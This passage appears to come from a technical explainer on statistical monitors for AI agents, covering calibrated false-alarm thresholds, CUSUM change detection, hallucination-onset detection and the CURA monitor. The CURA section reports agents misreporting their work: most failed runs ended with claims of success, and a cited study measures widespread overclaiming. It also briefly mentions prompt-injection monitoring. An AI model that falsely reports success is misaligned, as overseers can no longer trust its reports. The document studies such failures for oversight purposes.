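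They split the labelled runs in half at random and train the classifiers on one half. For each successful run in the other half, they compute M(t) at every step and record the maximum. They then sort the n maxima from smallest to largest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the false-alarm probability is at most α. To see why, let q be the value that a successful run's maximum exceeds with probability α. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q, which requires at least k of the n maxima to be below q. Each maximum is below q with probability at most 1 − α, so the probability that at least k are below q is at most δ.

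The proof doesn't depend on what M(t) means and would work equally well for the raw verifier scores or for random numbers, so a bad classifier reduces only the test's power. The proof also needs no correction for repeated looks, because the maximum covers the whole run.

Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the false-alarm probability is at most α + δ. The researchers set α to 90% of the overall target and δ to the other 10%, so a target of 10% means α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. With 200 successful runs, the rule then uses the 192nd smallest maximum as the threshold, so only 8 runs (4%) exceed it. This is well below the permitted 9%, which leaves a margin for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

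With too few runs, no maximum is high enough. Even the largest of the n maxima falls below q with probability up to (1 − α)ⁿ, so the method needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.0943 ≈ 48.8, so the shop needs at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. The required number grows quickly as the target gets stricter.

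| Target false-alarm probability | α | δ | Successful runs needed for the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.005 | 116 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 765 |

These are successful runs in one half of the data. An agent that succeeds 57% of the time would need about 170 labelled runs in total for a 10% target.

### What E-valuator caught, and what it saved

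Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools such as search, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The researchers calibrated the method on 20% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

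The verifiers were weak, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The simplest alternative was to raise an alarm whenever the verifier's estimated probability of success fell below α. This doesn't control false alarms even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated. In an example from the paper, the verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are right. Raising an alarm below 1% then flags about half of all successful runs, because that many come from the group with a 0.5% chance.

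The researchers also applied their calibrated threshold to the raw scores, and tried the estimated ratio with a randomised version of Ville's threshold. The results below are for HotpotQA with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verifier | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
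| Verifier scores with calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On all six datasets, E-valuator had the highest power of the methods that stayed within the limit, with some ties. The thresholded verifier was at a disadvantage because it used less than a third of its false-alarm allowance. If it also flagged other runs at random until its false-alarm rate reached 0.31, its power would be about 0.50. That is still far below E-valuator's 0.78, so using the ratio does detect more failing runs from the same scores. Few operators would accept a 40% limit, though, because it allows so many good runs to be lost.

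The token savings are less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's correct answers (49% accuracy instead of 57%) while using 84% of the tokens. The three methods based on verifier scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping 16% of the problems at random would also save about 16% of the tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers. The best result in the paper, 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens, is a clearer gain.

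Early stopping saves more tokens when most runs fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, monitored a small coding agent that solved only 22 of 120 test problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. They used rules learned from past runs instead of verifier scores, such as conditions on repeated failed actions and tool errors, and bet on how often these rules fire. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34% of the tokens, although 22 successes are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

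### One calibrated threshold instead

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the classifiers and the ratio are necessary. Their monitor uses neither and raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed number λ, so all the labelled runs can be used to choose λ.

They choose it in one of two ways. The first, conformal risk control, bounds the false-alarm probability on average over calibration sets. If f of the n successful calibration runs would have caused an alarm, it takes the largest λ for which

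(f + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted rate. With 200 successful runs and a limit of 10%, λ may flag 19 of them, compared with 8 under E-valuator's rule. Nine successful runs are enough to use it at all. The drawback is that for almost half of all calibration sets, the actual false-alarm probability will be slightly above 10%. The second way uses an upper confidence bound and, like E-valuator, keeps the rate below the limit with probability 1 − δ.

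The researchers compared these monitors on mathematics problems from MATH. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A process reward model supplied the scores. Both single-threshold monitors and E-valuator with its calibrated threshold kept false alarms within their limits. E-valuator had about the same power as the single threshold set by a confidence bound. The single thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps on average, and E-valuator flagged them considerably later.

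That average covers only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches failures whose signs appear late will look slower. Part of the difference may therefore not be a real disadvantage. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order in their own tests. On HotpotQA, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 3.2 steps on average and the thresholded verifier after 4.3.

The two papers seem to conflict, since a calibrated threshold on raw scores was the weak competitor in one and nearly the same method was the recommended monitor in the other. The quality of the verifiers probably explains much of this. One very low score from a good verifier is enough to identify a failing run, so a ratio adds little, whereas each score from a poor verifier is weak evidence and it helps to combine them. Two further experiments by Schirmer and colleagues fit this explanation. The single thresholds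 had the highest power on FineHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, where the verifier was trained for that task. E-valuator had the highest power on conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier.

A better verifier can matter more than a better test. When the researchers scored Mistral-7B's output with its own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, instead of a process reward model, power at a 30% limit fell from above 0.9 to around 0.5 with every monitor they used.

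Sequential statistics can also do worse than a plain threshold. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) compares ways of giving early warning of failure in dialogues. One of them, FIRMBOUND, is based on the sequential probability ratio test. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) was 0.73 on one dataset, compared with 0.82 for a threshold, and 0.50 on another, compared with 0.73 for a threshold.

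One weakness of a single threshold is that it treats a score of 0.6 the same at step 2 and step 20, even if scores normally fall as a run gets longer. E-valuator's separate classifiers can learn such patterns. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from spreading alarms over time. They read an agent's internal activations and set a separately calibrated threshold at each of the first six rounds. In one online shopping test, with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, these thresholds saved 55% of the tokens, while the best check at a single round saved 8%. They didn't compare this with one threshold applied at every round, which would have been a stronger baseline.

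A single threshold is therefore the better starting point for a team with a strong verifier or only a few dozen labelled runs. E-valuator is worth trying when the verifier is weak, evidence builds up over many actions, and several hundred labelled runs are available, including enough long ones to train the later classifiers. In the experiments, all of E-valuator's calculations took under a minute on a laptop once the scores existed, so computing time hardly matters.

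### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Both methods assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs, but the false-alarm guarantee requires this only of successful runs. If the agent starts failing in new ways, the monitor may miss those failures, but its false-alarm probability stays the same. The guarantee no longer holds if successful runs change. For example, the shop might start selling furniture, so that a disputed refund takes fifteen actions instead of six because the agent has to arrange a collection. More successful runs will then cross the threshold because each one has more chances to do so.

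*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Gao monitored the internal activations of an agent facing prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads, and set thresholds with the same kind of order-statistic bound. Two monitors with thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate to at most 10% had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

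Replacing the model inside the agent is another likely cause of trouble. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested predictors of success and failure on ten agents, each time using predictors trained only on other coding agents. Large errors were not widespread, but when the predictor stopped runs of GPT-5 mini because success seemed almost certain, its confidence was typically about 14 percentage points higher than the actual success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, predictions of failure were overconfident by about 11 points. An operator who changes the model can't tell in advance whether the new one will produce similar errors, so collecting new calibration runs is safer.

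E-valuator's bound also requires the calibration runs to be independent, as Gao points out for the same calculation. Fifty runs about five customers' disputes provide much less information than fifty unrelated runs, but the formula treats both sets the same. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, but its bound is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

Both guarantees apply to a single run, but an operator may care about a whole task. If the agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and each would succeed, a false-alarm probability of 5% per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who lets the agent retry can control false alarms per task by grouping all the attempts at each task, taking the maximum over the successful ones, and counting each task once in the calibration set.

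## Catching a change at an unknown moment: CUSUM and the onset of hallucination

A gambler who has bet on a 3% failure rate against 1% since launch loses more the longer the agent works well, and she must win those losses back before she can raise an alarm. If the refund agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 3% after 10,000 tasks, her log-wealth has typically fallen to about −92 by then. Her alarm comes some 7,200 tasks after the change, by which time the agent has mishandled more than 200 further refunds.

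E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a remedy in 1954. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as the SPRT but never lets the sum fall below zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), with C(0) = 0.

For the refund agent, ℓ(t) is 1.099 if task t fails and −0.0204 if it succeeds. The monitor raises an alarm when C(t) reaches a threshold h.

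When the sum is at zero, successes leave it there. A failure raises it to 1.10, and the next 54 successes bring it back to zero, so an isolated failure soon stops counting. With h = 9.21, nine failures trigger an alarm if at most 33 successes in total come between them. If more successes come between them, the alarm takes more failures. One can think of CUSUM as a series of SPRTs with a lower threshold of zero, in which the shop starts a new test each time the agent passes. A long good period therefore doesn't delay the alarm, because the sum can't be below zero when the change comes.

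### The guarantee on false alarms

A close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, makes the false-alarm guarantee easy to prove. Suppose a new gambler arrives before every task with one unit of money, and all of them bet on 3% against 1%. If L(t) is the likelihood ratio for task t (3 for a failure, about 0.98 for a success), their total wealth is

R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) × L(t), with R(0) = 0.

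The procedure raises an alarm when R(t) reaches a threshold A. As long as the failure rate is 1%, each gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit, so the expected total after t tasks is t. When the alarm is raised, the expected total likewise equals the expected number of tasks so far. The total is then at least A, so the average run length is also at least A.

CUSUM follows only the richest gambler. Whenever C(t) is above zero, her wealth is e^{C(t)}, which can't exceed the gamblers' combined wealth. A CUSUM with threshold h therefore never raises its alarm before a Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with threshold e^h, and its average run length is at least e^h. To guarantee an average run length of at least 10,000 tasks, the shop sets h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21.

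Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, noticed that this proof barely uses the likelihood ratio. It works for any non-negative process M for which

E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ and under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. They call such a process an e-detector. To build one, they open a new e-process at every step and take either the sum, as Shiryaev and Roberts do, or the maximum, as Page does. An alarm at 1/α then guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. As with the gambler's test, the guarantee survives dependence between tasks if each task's chance of failing, given the past, is at most 1%.

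Their own example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that played badly in the 2010–11 season. The null hypothesis was that the team loses by at least one point per game on average, and the researchers looked for an improvement to an average win of more than one point. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first back with the team. The researchers didn't need a simulator or a long record of earlier games to set the threshold.

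### How long the alarm takes

After the change, the average task adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence D to the sum, so the delay is roughly h/D. For the refund agent, D is 0.0132, and a threshold of 9.21 gives a delay of about 700 tasks. Guaranteeing an average run length of 1,000,000 tasks takes a threshold of 13.8 and raises the delay to about 1,050 tasks. Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds about 175 tasks to the delay, because the threshold is the logarithm of that run length. The main reason to use CUSUM is that the shop can make false alarms a hundred times rarer while increasing the delay by only about half.

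Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the trade-off on a single simulated run. The observations have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a change too small to see in the raw data. A CUSUM with h = 2 raises its alarm 60 steps after the change. Lowering h to 1 would speed up detection, but it causes a false alarm at step 112.

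The delay is much longer when failures are rare. If the promised rate is 0.01% and the agent's actual rate rises to 0.03%, D falls to about 0.00013 and the same threshold gives a delay of about 71,000 tasks. About 21 failures still occur before the alarm in both cases, because the evidence that distinguishes the two rates comes mostly from failures. For wrongly paid refunds, 21 may be acceptable. If each failure were a deleted database, the shop would need some other protection, because the monitor can detect the change only from failures that have already happened.

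### What the optimality theorems promise

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that no procedure can do much better when false alarms are very rare. As the required average run length A grows, the worst-case delay of every procedure is at least

(ln A)/D

to first order, and CUSUM attains this. A detector that may raise a false alarm only once in A tasks needs about ln A units of evidence before it can stop, and each task supplies D of them on average. The delay here is Lorden's worst-case average, and for CUSUM the worst history before a change is one that leaves the sum at zero.

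Moustakides (1986) then showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, not only in the limit. Among all procedures with at least the same average run length, none has a smaller worst-case delay. The theorem requires independent observations. It also requires the distributions before and after the change to be fully known, as Nie and Yue (2026) point out in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*.

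Whether it makes sense to plan for the worst history depends on what causes the change. According to *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Lorden's measure suits changes whose timing may depend on what the monitor has already observed. For example, an attacker might watch the sum and strike when it is at zero. A milder criterion is better suited to a model update that arrives on a fixed date. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak considered the average delay among runs with no false alarm before the change. A variant of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is almost optimal when this delay is measured at the worst change time.

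The exact optimum was unknown until September 2026, when *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterised the smallest possible delay for every finite average run length and gave a way to compute rules that come arbitrarily close to it. These rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but each new gambler's stake and the alarm threshold can change over time. In one example with yes-or-no observations, the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold, even one with a head start. For very long run lengths, all of these procedures have the same delay to first order, so the shop could reasonably choose whichever is easiest to run.

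### The formulas at ordinary run lengths

The first-order formulas can be far off for run lengths that an operator would use. If the shop raises an alarm at the first failure of the agent with a promised failure rate of 0.01%, the average run length is exactly 10,000 tasks, and the alarm detects a rise to 0.03% after about 3,300 tasks. Lorden's formula gives a minimum detection delay of 71,000 tasks. The two results are compatible because the bound holds only as the run length tends to infinity, and 10,000 tasks at the promised rate contain just one failure on average.

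The guarantee of e^h is loose for the same reason. With rates of 1% and 3% and independent tasks, a CUSUM with h = 9.21 has an actual average run length of about 1.6 million tasks, 160 times the guaranteed 10,000 or so. Gamblers who arrived within a few dozen tasks of each other have placed nearly the same bets, so their total wealth far exceeds the richest one's. The Shiryaev-Roberts guarantee is much tighter. With a threshold of 10,000, its average run length is between 10,000 and about 30,000 tasks, because one failure can at most triple the total. This is why Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when the threshold has to come from the guarantee.

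An operator who trusts the 1% figure and believes the tasks are independent can calculate or simulate the average run length instead. A CUSUM threshold of about 4.2 is then enough for an average run length of 10,000 tasks, and the worst-case delay falls to about 270 tasks. Simulation needs more care if the observations depend on one another. Nie and Yue set their thresholds by resampling whole blocks of data from normal operation, which keeps most of the dependence between neighbouring observations.

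### When the failure rate rises less than expected

These delays all assume that the rate rises to 3%. If it rises but stays below 1.82%, the rate at which successes and failures cancel out, the sum drifts downwards even though the agent fails more often than promised. Because of the reset, the monitor still raises an alarm eventually, but only when several failures happen to come close together.

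The table gives the expected number of tasks until an alarm for three versions of the monitor, each starting from a sum of zero. The last two have the same real average run length.

| Real failure rate | Tuned for 3%, h = 4.2 | Tuned for 3%, h = 9.21 | Tuned for 1.5%, h = 7.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (no change) | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 1.5% | 1,800 | 18,000 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 700 | 2,500 | 2,200 |
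| 3% | 270 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 120 | 260 | 470 |

Raising the threshold from 4.2 to 9.21 makes false alarms 160 times rarer, but it multiplies the delay by about 2.4 when the real rate is 3% and by ten when it is 1.5%.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, worked out how the detection delay of a CUSUM grows with its average run length, A, when its scores may be wrong. The delay grows with ln A if the scores drift upwards after the change, with (ln A)² if they have no drift, and as a power of A if they drift downwards. The exponent of that power is θ₁/θ₀, where θ₁ and θ₀ are the non-zero values of θ for which the expected value of e raised to θ times the score is 1 after and before the change, respectively. For a refund agent that slips to 1.5% and a monitor tuned for 3%, the exponent is 0.34, so when A is large, making false alarms a thousand times rarer multiplies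 the delay by about ten. An earlier theorem had put the delay at infinity when the scores drift downwards, but Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample.

Some agents save the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it as a one-step answer. The saved answer becomes stale when the underlying facts change. Many systems decide whether to keep it by adding a point for each success and subtracting a point for each failure. If the score has an upper limit, this rule is a CUSUM, and the equal weights determine which change it is tuned to detect. With a normal failure rate of 5%, it is tuned for a rise to 95%. If an edit to the facts raises the rate only to 25%, successes still outnumber failures, so the score tends to move away from an alarm. The detection delay then grows as A^0.373, where A is the average run length, the mean number of uses before a false alarm. Log-likelihood weights for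 this smaller change make one failure count as much as about seven successes. At an average run length of about 160,000, they detect the change after 41 uses, which is 5.7 times faster than equal weights. At three million, they detect it after 54 uses, which is 13 times faster.

Counters without an upper limit have the same defect as the gambler who bets from launch, because a memory's count rises while the memory works and must fall back before the system drops it. Zhou and colleagues tested two such counters, modelled on the agent systems ExpeL and ACE, on questions about a knowledge base that they edited during the test. Of 156 memories that went stale, the two counters still had 50% and 47% in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio weights. Most of these memories were failing on at least three quarters of their uses, so their counts were falling, and much of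 the delay came from how high the counts had risen earlier.

The power law itself had a smaller effect in practice. On 217 memories that had become only partly stale, equal weights with a limit needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weights tested. The theorem describes very long run lengths, and at shorter ones a chance cluster of failures occurs soon enough.

An operator who knows only a range for the new failure rate should tune the monitor to the lower end. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the best choice in the worst case, to first order. In the last column of the table, the monitor tuned for 1.5% is three times faster at that rate and about 50% slower at 3%. The method of mixtures also works here, since the average of several e-detectors, each tuned to a different rate, is also an e-detector.

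The rate before the change can be just as hard to specify. Saha and Ramdas extended e-detectors to the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, so the null hypothesis is only that the distribution stays the same.

### Finding the word where an answer goes wrong

Xie proposes change detection for tracking how often a language model hallucinates (states things that are false or that its sources don't support) across queries. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies it within a single answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a monitor that checks the tokens as the model writes them could interrupt the answer when it goes wrong. Researchers usually grade such monitors by how well they classify individual tokens. Itkin instead measures how many tokens pass between the start of the hallucination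 and the alarm.

The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked every hallucinated passage. The test set has 2,700 answers averaging about 126 tokens, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucination. The change point is the first token of the first marked passage. In the training data, a faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one 0.44% of the time. A hallucinated token is followed by another 91% of the time, so a hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average.

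For each token, the monitor receives 33 numbers, including the probabilities the model gave to its own words and the output of a second model that checks whether one text supports another. Itkin estimates the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at about 3.5 per token. With an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of ln 100/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

An ordinary CUSUM needs the probability distribution of the 33 numbers in both states, which nobody knows. Itkin first fitted bell curves to each number separately, and the resulting CUSUM took about 41 tokens. The alternative is to learn the score. A classifier trained to tell hallucinated tokens from faithful ones learns, in the ideal case, log-odds that equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. Itkin trained a small recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and carries a memory of earlier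 ones, and put its estimated probability p(t) into Page's recursion:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) − k).

The constant k is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful tokens and the average for hallucinated tokens. The sum therefore tends to fall on faithful text and rise on hallucinated text, even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated.

These are the results at an average run length of 100 tokens. The delays cover only the onsets that each monitor caught.

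| Monitor | Average delay in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a plain threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The learned CUSUM has the shortest delay but also misses the most onsets, so its shorter delay may partly reflect which onsets it catches. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. As expected, doubling the average run length to 200 tokens raised the learned CUSUM's delay, from 11.5 to 13.3 tokens.

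Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for single tokens. Of the 19 tokens saved, Itkin attributes about 13 to the nonlinear classifier and 4.5 to adding up its scores with CUSUM. The remaining two, from the network's memory of earlier tokens, are within the noise.

The best delay is still about nine times the theoretical minimum. Itkin traces much of the gap to the score, which gains only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5. At that rate, the first-order formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two is harder to explain. Successive scores are strongly correlated, but the standard correction for this predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, far more than he observed. Rescaling the scores can't shorten the delay, because it changes the threshold in the same proportion. Itkin also added a feature that measures how much the model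 contradicts itself when asked again. The feature contained new information but didn't make the trained monitor any faster.

The minimum of 1.3 tokens is uncertain. It assumes the same bell curves that produced a poor detector, although an estimate without that assumption gives a similar 1.6. The formula also treats tokens as independent, but several of the 33 numbers are computed over a stretch of text. Itkin notes that the true minimum is therefore probably higher. The formula also holds only in the limit of long average run lengths, and 100 is short.

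The false-alarm setting matters more for anyone who wants to use such a monitor. One false alarm per 100 tokens amounts to about one per answer. Suppose a monitor raised alarms at random, with probability 1% at each token, on a 126-token answer whose hallucination starts halfway through. It would catch the onset about 25% of the time, with an average delay of 28 tokens. The linear classifier is hardly better than that. The recurrent network is clearly faster, but its delay of 11.5 tokens is about the length of a typical hallucinated passage, and only about a third of passages last longer than 11 tokens.

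To keep false alarms to 1% of answers, the average run length would have to be more than 10,000 tokens. That doubles the logarithm in the delay formula, so most hallucinated passages would end before the alarm.

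## Alarms for computer-use agents: CURA

A computer-use agent operates a desktop as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a monitor that runs a CUSUM inside each of such an agent's runs. The behavioural assumption under test is that this run behaves like a successful one. As with E-valuator, a false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded, but CURA needs no second model to score the agent's actions.

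The monitored agent has three parts, all based on the language model qwen3.7-plus. A gate checks whether the task is possible, a planner lists intermediate goals, and an executor works through them in at most 100 steps. The agent succeeded on 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work such as editing spreadsheets and images, and failed on the other 71.

The executor's own reports would have revealed almost none of the failures. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, and the executor never used its command for declaring failure. This may be partly because the researchers told it to reserve that command for unrecoverable errors and not to question the gate's verdict. But other agents also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the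 model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that denied the gap or didn't mention it.

### Six signals at every step

CURA uses only the screenshots and the log that the software around the agent already keeps. After each step it computes six signals.

| Signal | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Changes of plan | Share of the last ten steps at which the agent's reasoning contained a phrase such as "different approach" or "going in circles" |
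| Unusual effort | How improbable the step's duration, output, amount of reasoning and change on screen would be for the same type of action in a successful run |
| Visual surprise | How far the next screen differs from a prediction learned from successful runs |
| Output tokens | How much text the model wrote |
| Spread over screens | How evenly the run has divided its steps among the screens it has visited |
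| Screen novelty | How much recent screens differ from earlier ones |

The monitor standardises each signal by subtracting a typical value and dividing by a standard deviation, both estimated from successful runs. It then adds the six standardised signals, reversing the sign of screen novelty because a run that stops reaching new screens is more likely to be stuck. Page's recursion then accumulates the sum S(t), minus an allowance of 0.5, into the running total W.

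Suppose the agent gets lost in a menu, and every signal moves half a standard deviation in the risky direction. S(t) is then 3, and W rises by 2.5 per step. After seven steps, W passes 16.97, the threshold for a 10% false-alarm limit. If every signal moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, W rises by 0.1 per step and doesn't reach the threshold within the 100 steps allowed.

According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), an allowance of 0.5 is a common default for a single standardised measurement, because the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect and the usual target is one standard deviation. A sum of six standardised signals would have a standard deviation of √6 ≈ 2.4 if they were uncorrelated, so the same allowance would suit a shift of only 0.4 standard deviations.

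### Choosing the threshold with Learn-then-Test

For the refund agent, each task added a log-likelihood ratio to the sum, so a threshold of h guaranteed an average run length of at least e^h. CURA's S(t) is not the logarithm of any likelihood ratio. Nobody knows how the six signals are distributed in successful or failing runs, and both the signals and the successive steps are correlated. If S(t) were a log-likelihood ratio, a threshold of 16.97 would guarantee an average run length of more than 20 million steps, but CURA raised about one false alarm for every 230 steps of successful work.

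Kumar and colleagues therefore chose the threshold with a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for tuning prediction systems. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that it causes false alarms on more than a share α of successful runs. The operator may use a threshold only if the data reject this hypothesis. If f of n successful calibration runs would have raised an alarm, the p-value is

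P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ f),

which is the probability of so few false alarms if the real rate were α. A threshold passes if this is at most δ, here 5%. With 100 calibration runs and α = 10%, four false alarms give a p-value of 2.4% and five give 5.8%, so a threshold passes with at most four.

Testing many thresholds would normally require a stricter significance level for each test. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from highest to lowest. They stop at the first threshold that doesn't pass and use the last one that did. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too low only if the first such threshold it tests passes, which happens with probability at most 5%. So with probability at least 95% over the choice of calibration runs, the false-alarm probability is at most α.

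Like E-valuator, CURA raises no alarms if it has too few successful runs to set a threshold. It needs at least 29 successful runs for α = 10% and 59 for α = 5%. Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases for one web agent, and the same calculation gave no usable threshold at either level.

When the only requirement is a limit on false alarms, this rule gives the same threshold as E-valuator's, apart from differences due to the spacing of the candidate thresholds. Learn-then-Test can also enforce several requirements at once. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it on robots to limit false alarms and also guarantee that the monitor catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. This requires calibration data that includes failures with known times. In 4 to 7 of the paper's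 14 experiments, depending on the target, no threshold met both requirements. CURA is calibrated on successes alone, so its guarantee doesn't cover missed failures.

Someone still has to determine which runs succeeded, because the agent's claims are unreliable. Of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, 64 had failed, and counting them as successes would raise the threshold. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a large effect from including failed runs in a robot monitor that updates its threshold during deployment. The monitor flagged 94% of failing runs by their end when it updated only after successes, but only 29% when it updated after every run.

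### What the alarm caught

| False-alarm limit α | Threshold | Realised false-alarm rate | Share of failures detected | Median lead in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 42.70 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 16.97 | 0.066 | 0.42 | 31 |
| 0.20 | 5.47 | 0.159 | 0.61 | 19 |

At α = 0.10, the monitor flagged 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, so about three in five alarms were correct. The false-alarm rates were measured on the same successes used to set the thresholds, and they are below α by design. With 290 successes, a threshold passes the binomial test at α = 0.10 only if it causes at most 20 false alarms.

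CURA takes much longer to raise an alarm when it is allowed fewer false alarms. In the example where the agent gets lost in a menu, the alarm comes after 3 steps at α = 0.20, 7 at 0.10 and 18 at 0.05. With true log-likelihood ratios, each halving of the false-alarm rate would raise the threshold by roughly the same amount. CURA's threshold rises by 11.5 when α drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and by 25.7 when it drops from 0.10 to 0.05, probably because some runs go badly for a long time and then succeed anyway.

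The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the end of the run, counted only for the failures that CURA detected. Since half of all failing runs last no more than 23 steps, a median lead of 31 means that most of the detected runs were unusually long. The median lead falls as α rises, even though each alarm comes sooner, because CURA also detects shorter runs at the lower threshold. An alarm long before the end may still come too late to prevent damage. For example, if the agent overwrites a file at step 5 and the alarm comes at step 20, the lead can be 30 steps even though the file was lost before the alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the labelled moment of failure.

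To check the thresholds on new runs, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the successful runs into three parts 200 times. They fitted the monitor on one part, set the threshold on another and measured false alarms on the third. The average false-alarm rates were 0.019, 0.056 and 0.140, and the monitor detected 24%, 41% and 56% of failures. The measured rate exceeded α in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, against a tolerance of 5%. The 6.5% isn't a concern, because the rate measured on a small test set can exceed 20% by chance when the true rate is lower.

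Failing runs tend to be longer than successful ones, so a simple timer is already a useful alarm. The researchers calibrated two such baselines in the same way, an alarm after a fixed number of steps and a CUSUM that uses only output tokens. The detection rates below come from the same kind of replay as those in the first table.

| False-alarm limit α | CURA | Output tokens only | Step count only |
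| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

At the strictest limit, CURA is hardly better than counting tokens. At α = 0.10 it catches six more failures than either baseline, and at α = 0.20 it catches ten more than the timer. For ranking finished runs, an eight-signal version of CURA had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the total token count, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10). The extra signals therefore seem to help mainly during a run, and only if the operator can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. For an operator who can't, an alarm at step 74, the timer's setting for α = 0.05, is a sensible first choice.

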